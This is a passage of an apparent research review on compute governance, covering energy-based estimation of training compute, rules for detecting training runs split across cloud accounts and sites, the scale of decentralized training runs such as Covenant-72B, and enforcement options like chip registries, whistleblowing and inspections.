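The V100 estimator's error of 10.4% is compatible with the A100 analysis's β of 1.16 because the two analyses treat energy per operation differently. The estimator's constants came from training jobs similar to those in its test. These jobs used one number format and kept the chips busy, so their energy per operation varied little. In the A100 analysis, the operator can choose any energy per operation within the measured range, and the verifier has to allow for every choice.

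The two percentages also have different bases. The V100 errors are relative to the true number of operations, while β is relative to the chip's capacity. At 40% utilisation, a β of 1.11 means the hidden work could be almost three times the declared work.

Suppose a developer declares a run of 0.95 × 10^26 operations, just below a threshold of 10^26. If the developer is honest and the V100 results apply, half of all estimates would fall between about 0.85 and 1.05 × 10^26. If the errors follow a bell curve, more than a third of estimates would wrongly put the run above the threshold. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* suggests judging estimators by how often they make this kind of mistake, which would be more useful to a regulator than an average error. As with other outside estimates this close to a threshold, only the developer's logs could show whether the run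 crossed it.

If the developer is using strategies like those in the V100 test, where the worst under-report was 41%, an estimate of 0.95 × 10^26 could come from a run of about 1.6 × 10^26. Such a run would be a serious violation, but the estimator would still detect a much larger one. A run of 3 × 10^26 with the same under-report would produce an estimate of about 1.8 × 10^26.

The worst-case analysis is less reassuring. The following figures assume that the formula for one A100 also applies to a whole cluster at 40% utilisation. With only a meter and a confirmed number format, the verifier could not rule out 2.6 × 10^26 hidden operations on top of the declared 0.95 × 10^26. With every condition in the table, the possible hidden operations would fall to about 0.11 × 10^26, but the total could still be 1.06 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. To be cleared under those conditions, the developer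 would have to declare less than about 0.89 × 10^26.

A middle case may be more realistic for a regulator that cares about useful training and cannot repeat the declared work. Using the energy cost of the measured transformer layer in the formula, but none of the other conditions, gives a β of about 0.22 at 40% utilisation. The verifier could then rule out more than about 0.5 × 10^26 hidden operations, which would expose a developer that declared 0.9 × 10^26 and used 3 × 10^26, provided the assumption about hidden work was right.

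Applying either study to a frontier cluster requires a lot of extrapolation. Neither study measured more than two chips at once, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Kimpson and colleagues leave the many-chip case open, because an operator could divide declared and hidden work among the chips in many ways. Both studies also took their energy readings from the chips themselves. An external meter would also register cooling and power supply losses, which would add to the uncertain overhead.

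Neither study covered training in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may be the hardest of these to estimate from energy use, because generating text and learning from it can use very different amounts of energy per operation. Baker and colleagues had left the conversion of metered energy into operations as an open research problem. The V100 results suggest that the problem is manageable when a cooperative operator is doing ordinary training. The A100 results suggest that a better power meter would not solve it if the operator is an adversary, since Kimpson and colleagues already assumed a perfect meter.

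## Models of detecting runs split across accounts, providers and sites

A meter reading, a bill or a satellite image covers one cluster, one customer account or one site. If a developer splits a training run across several clusters, accounts or sites, each part may be too small to attract attention even though the whole run exceeds a compute threshold. Splitting a run does not usually remove the legal duty that applies above the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, a model's total compute includes the compute used to train any earlier model whose parameters it starts from. But the authorities can enforce the duty only if someone recognizes that the parts belong to the same run.

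Nobody appears to have tested methods for detecting split runs on real customers. The evidence consists of a proposed detection rule, a game-theoretic model, a simulation, and the record of runs that developers have openly spread across the internet.

### Compute structuring

In financial regulation, "structuring" means splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) studies the AI equivalent, compute structuring, which means splitting or reshaping a workload so that no single part triggers a rule.

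A developer can split a run into consecutive jobs, perhaps at different providers, with each job continuing to train the model from where the last one stopped. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest and most economical approach, because it hardly changes the technical work. A developer can also split a run into parallel jobs in different places, which train copies of one model and periodically combine their updates. Or it can keep the run whole and disguise it as other work, such as serving users or simulating the weather.

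### A rule that adds up a customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier run. In their model, each provider verifies its customers and records the size, duration and network use of their jobs without reading any code. Providers also report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of legal names. The developer wants to finish within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist count the method as a success if it stretches a secret run to three years or more, because the frontier would have advanced by then.

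The provider first asks the customer what a job is for, and accepts the answer if it is "training". For every other job, it checks whether the total operations, the operations per second and the speed of the network between servers exceed set limits. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, one that exceeds none counts as non-training, and one that exceeds one or two is "potentially training". Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job cannot bring it below the limits, because an operator can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs.

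The suggested limit for total operations is 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2023 US executive order, because a modest job may be part of a larger run. The checker then adds up each customer's flagged jobs. Jobs that ran one after another count together automatically, while jobs that ran at the same time count together only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the sum reaches the legal threshold, or the combined rate exceeds its limit, the customer faces an inspection.

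Suppose a developer performs 10^26 operations as 50 consecutive jobs of 2 × 10^24 each. On 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, each job takes two days and the whole run takes 100. Every job is only 2% of the legal threshold, but all 50 exceed 10^24, so the provider flags them all. Whether the sum reaches 10^26 depends on which jobs the checker can link:

| Jobs the checker can link | Total | Reaches 10^26? |
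|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^24 | No |
| Ten jobs at one of five providers | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| 25 jobs under one of two company names | 5 × 10^25 | No |
| All 50 | 10^26 | Yes |

The rate limit makes the rule much stricter than the sum alone. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a frontier model would take at least three to four years to train. For a model that needs 10^26 operations, a three-year minimum means a limit of about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, and the cluster in the example is about 11 times faster. The developer's first job would therefore trigger an inspection, even if the checker could not link it to any other job.

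Many innocent customers would face one too. At 40% utilisation, about 2,700 H100s would exceed the limit, and renting that many for a year costs around $47 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A stock of 20 million H100-equivalents could fill more than 7,000 such clusters. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be able to pay for frontier training, but far more companies can pay for 2,700 H100s. A telemetry classifier could clear many of these customers, although the best-tested classifier still wrongly flagged about 3% of other work.

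### How well the argument holds up

Seferis and Fist support their rule by reasoning through cases. They did not test it on real or simulated workloads, and they give no figures for the limits on network speed and data exchange. Their conclusion that detection is "probably both feasible and practical" is therefore a judgement about the design and is not based on any detection rate.

Linking jobs to one customer matters most when each part of a run is small enough to stay below the rate limit. The rule starts from a single customer identifier, so it is only as reliable as the identity checks behind it, and shell companies and resellers make those checks harder. Seferis and Fist consider sharing reports between providers technically easy but politically difficult, since the United States, the EU and China would all have to cooperate. Ansari adds that classifiers become less accurate when a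 developer distributes training across providers.

The assumption of fewer than ten providers also looks too optimistic. It may be true of companies that can host a whole frontier run, but many more can host part of one. The rule does not cover developers that train on their own company's chips, which account for about half of frontier computing.

Seferis and Fist wrote that their method would fail if the parts of a training run needed to exchange almost no data, though they thought such training unlikely. The experiments they cited had cut data exchange about 500-fold, but used only four servers and models of up to a billion parameters. They argued that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a frontier run with a large and regular flow of data between its parts.

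*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters whose training participants exchanged fewer and smaller updates. Together, these two changes reduced the data exchanged more than 4,000-fold.

Seferis and Fist would set the limit on data exchange by multiplying the size of a frontier model by its number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, with two bytes per parameter and about a million updates, the product is roughly 800 million gigabytes. A limit a thousand times lower would be 800,000 gigabytes, but a run that exchanged 4,000 times less data would stay under it, at about 200,000. A regulator could set a lower limit, but ordinary transfers of datasets and backups between a company's jobs would then start to exceed it.

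The limit on network speed has a similar weakness, as do proposals to put slow links between groups of chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, which tested such links in small experiments, identifies advances in distributed training as the main threat to these proposals. Seferis and Fist suggest that regulators follow the research closely and, if the communication needed for training falls far enough, turn to hardware that can prove what it has computed.

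### Compute governance as a game

RAND, an American research organisation, modelled compute governance as a game in *Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance* (2025). Each player chooses its action based on what it expects the others to do. Seferis and Fist check their rule against a list of known evasions, but a player in a game can choose an evasion after learning the rule. A threshold on operations alone leaves a gap here, because the developer decides how many operations go into each job.

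Ansari's account of the RAND analysis includes two kinds of evidence that do not depend on the size of a job. One is the customer's identity and intentions, which a provider can collect regardless of the threshold. The other is the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, which make up most of a neural network's arithmetic. Splitting a run should leave this share roughly unchanged. But inference consists largely of the same operations, so the signal probably distinguishes AI from other computing better than it distinguishes training from inference.

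A much simpler game, with invented figures, shows how detection and penalties interact. A developer that cares only about money would compare the two sides of

gain from splitting = cost of duties avoided − cost of splitting − (chance of detection × penalty)

Suppose the duties would cost a developer $20 million and splitting the run to avoid them costs $5 million. If the penalty is $1 million, the maximum for one violation in California, the developer saves $14 million by splitting even if detection is certain. If the penalty is $300 million, about what the EU could impose on a company with €10 billion in turnover, splitting loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 5%.

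The cost of splitting a run can also deter developers. Splitting it over time costs very little, but spreading it over distant sites wastes computing power. If this added half to the price of a $150 million run, the developer would spend an extra $75 million even if nobody caught it. A state might accept that expense, as it might accept the cost of a disguise.

### How large low-communication runs have become

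Ordinary training exchanges far too much data for internet links. Low-communication training avoids this problem by having separate groups of chips exchange updates only rarely. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large cloud companies using it to combine several of their own clusters and communities using it to pool chips over the internet.

The largest published training run over the internet appears to be Covenant-72B. It had about 20 participants, each with eight NVIDIA B200s, according to the newsletter *ImportAI 449*. Lidin and colleagues report that the model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6% but beat Covenant-72B on several other tests. *ImportAI 449* says Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned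 now.

A smaller run shows that participants need little in common. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them consumer hardware with internet connections. Machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times, but the run still processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster.

The table applies the formula 6 × N × D to the published sizes. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience are earlier training runs over the internet by the companies Prime Intellect and Nous Research, respectively.

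| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Growth needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 390-fold |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 170-fold |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 35-fold |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21-fold |

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest decentralized runs at 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B's training compute falls within that range, so the published runs of 2026 have not narrowed the gap with the largest models.

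Epoch AI found that the compute used by the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. It calculated that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but thought this unlikely to happen within the decade. Growth in internet runs already seems to have slowed, since the trend implied a run of about 10^25 operations by the end of 2026 and nobody appears to have published one.

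Epoch AI expects the supply of chips to be a tighter limit than the internet. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power for 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The computers that maintain Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which could buy enough AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Each operation also contributes less to training when a run has many participants. In one set of experiments, going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Extrapolating to 10,000 groups, Epoch AI estimates that a run would need six times as much compute as a centralised one to get the same result.

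For enforcement, a training run's distance from the legal thresholds matters more than its distance from the frontier. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much training compute to reach the EU's threshold and about 210 times as much to reach California's. A network the size of Folding@home could exceed the EU's threshold while remaining far behind the leading companies.

These runs are evidence that the training works. But their organisers recruited participants openly, and Pluralis published a live dashboard, so the runs provide little evidence about whether anyone could keep such a run secret.

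Large companies are more likely to spread a run over a few very large sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt single sites first. Each site would be easy to find in satellite images, but a regulator would still have to add the sites together to measure the whole run.

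In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that developers could exceed existing compute thresholds by training across many small sites, though at a higher cost than training in one place. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty about its figures above 10^26 operations.

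### Responses to splitting

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that proposes an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. In the study, Rahman rates six possible responses by how well they would work against private groups and states, and by how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are Rahman's judgements and are not based on tests.

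| Response | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration of clusters by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

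Rahman recommends the first four. Traffic monitoring gets the lowest rating because encryption hides the content of the traffic and low-communication training produces little of it. Seferis and Fist had expected this traffic to reveal a split run, but they were considering jobs at cloud providers, where normal training sends almost no traffic outside. A split run's traffic is much harder to notice among all internet traffic.

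MIRI's proposed agreement would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a limit about 6,000 times lower than the one in the US order of 2023. The limit was originally based only on speed, but memory also restricts the size of the model that a site can train. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a second trigger at 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimated that the memory trigger would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. A month later, Rahman put the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 operations.

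The low burden rating for memory registration may not last. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory and would be exempt. A server with eight of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips has about 1,500 GB and the speed of 18 H100s, so it would exceed both limits. Every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register, and so would a university department with a single new server. Registration also does not help directly with clusters below the limits. If inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it belonged to a larger run.

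Chip tracking is more promising because splitting a run makes training less efficient, so the developer needs more chips. If splitting tripled the 29,000 H100s needed for 10^26 operations in 100 days, the developer would have to obtain 87,000 untracked chips. To miss the whole run, a registry covering 20 million chips would then have to lose track of about one chip in 230, instead of one in 700. Location checks would help investigators find the chips, but current chips lack the mechanisms for this, and owners often cannot add them later.

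Counters built into chips could record operations regardless of which account was using the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that such counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A regulator would still have to work out which chips had contributed to the same model.

Whistleblowing becomes more likely as a secret project adds sites, since each site needs people to set it up and maintain it. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be 18% with 20 people and over 99% with 500. In practice, the chances are not independent, and a technician who does not know what a server is for has nothing to report. Splitting a run among cloud accounts would also need far fewer people than running hundreds of sites.

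Rewards could make people more likely to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would reward people for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training runs.

Financial records can connect sites that seem unrelated, because someone has to pay for all of them. Rahman proposes that investigators look for split chip purchases the way they look for split bank deposits. This should work well against a private company buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware in a market economy. It would probably work less well against smaller runs, whose purchases are harder to distinguish from ordinary business.

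Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia carried out 18 a year. Without good leads, that many inspections would be unlikely to find a distributed run. If 500 of a country's 100,000 industrial buildings each held part of a run, 18 random inspections would have about a 9% chance of finding any of them. Finding one site could expose the rest of the network, but the run might also continue without it, so Rahman recommends coordinated inspections of all the suspected sites. If a state were behind the run, the leads would have to come largely from foreign intelligence.
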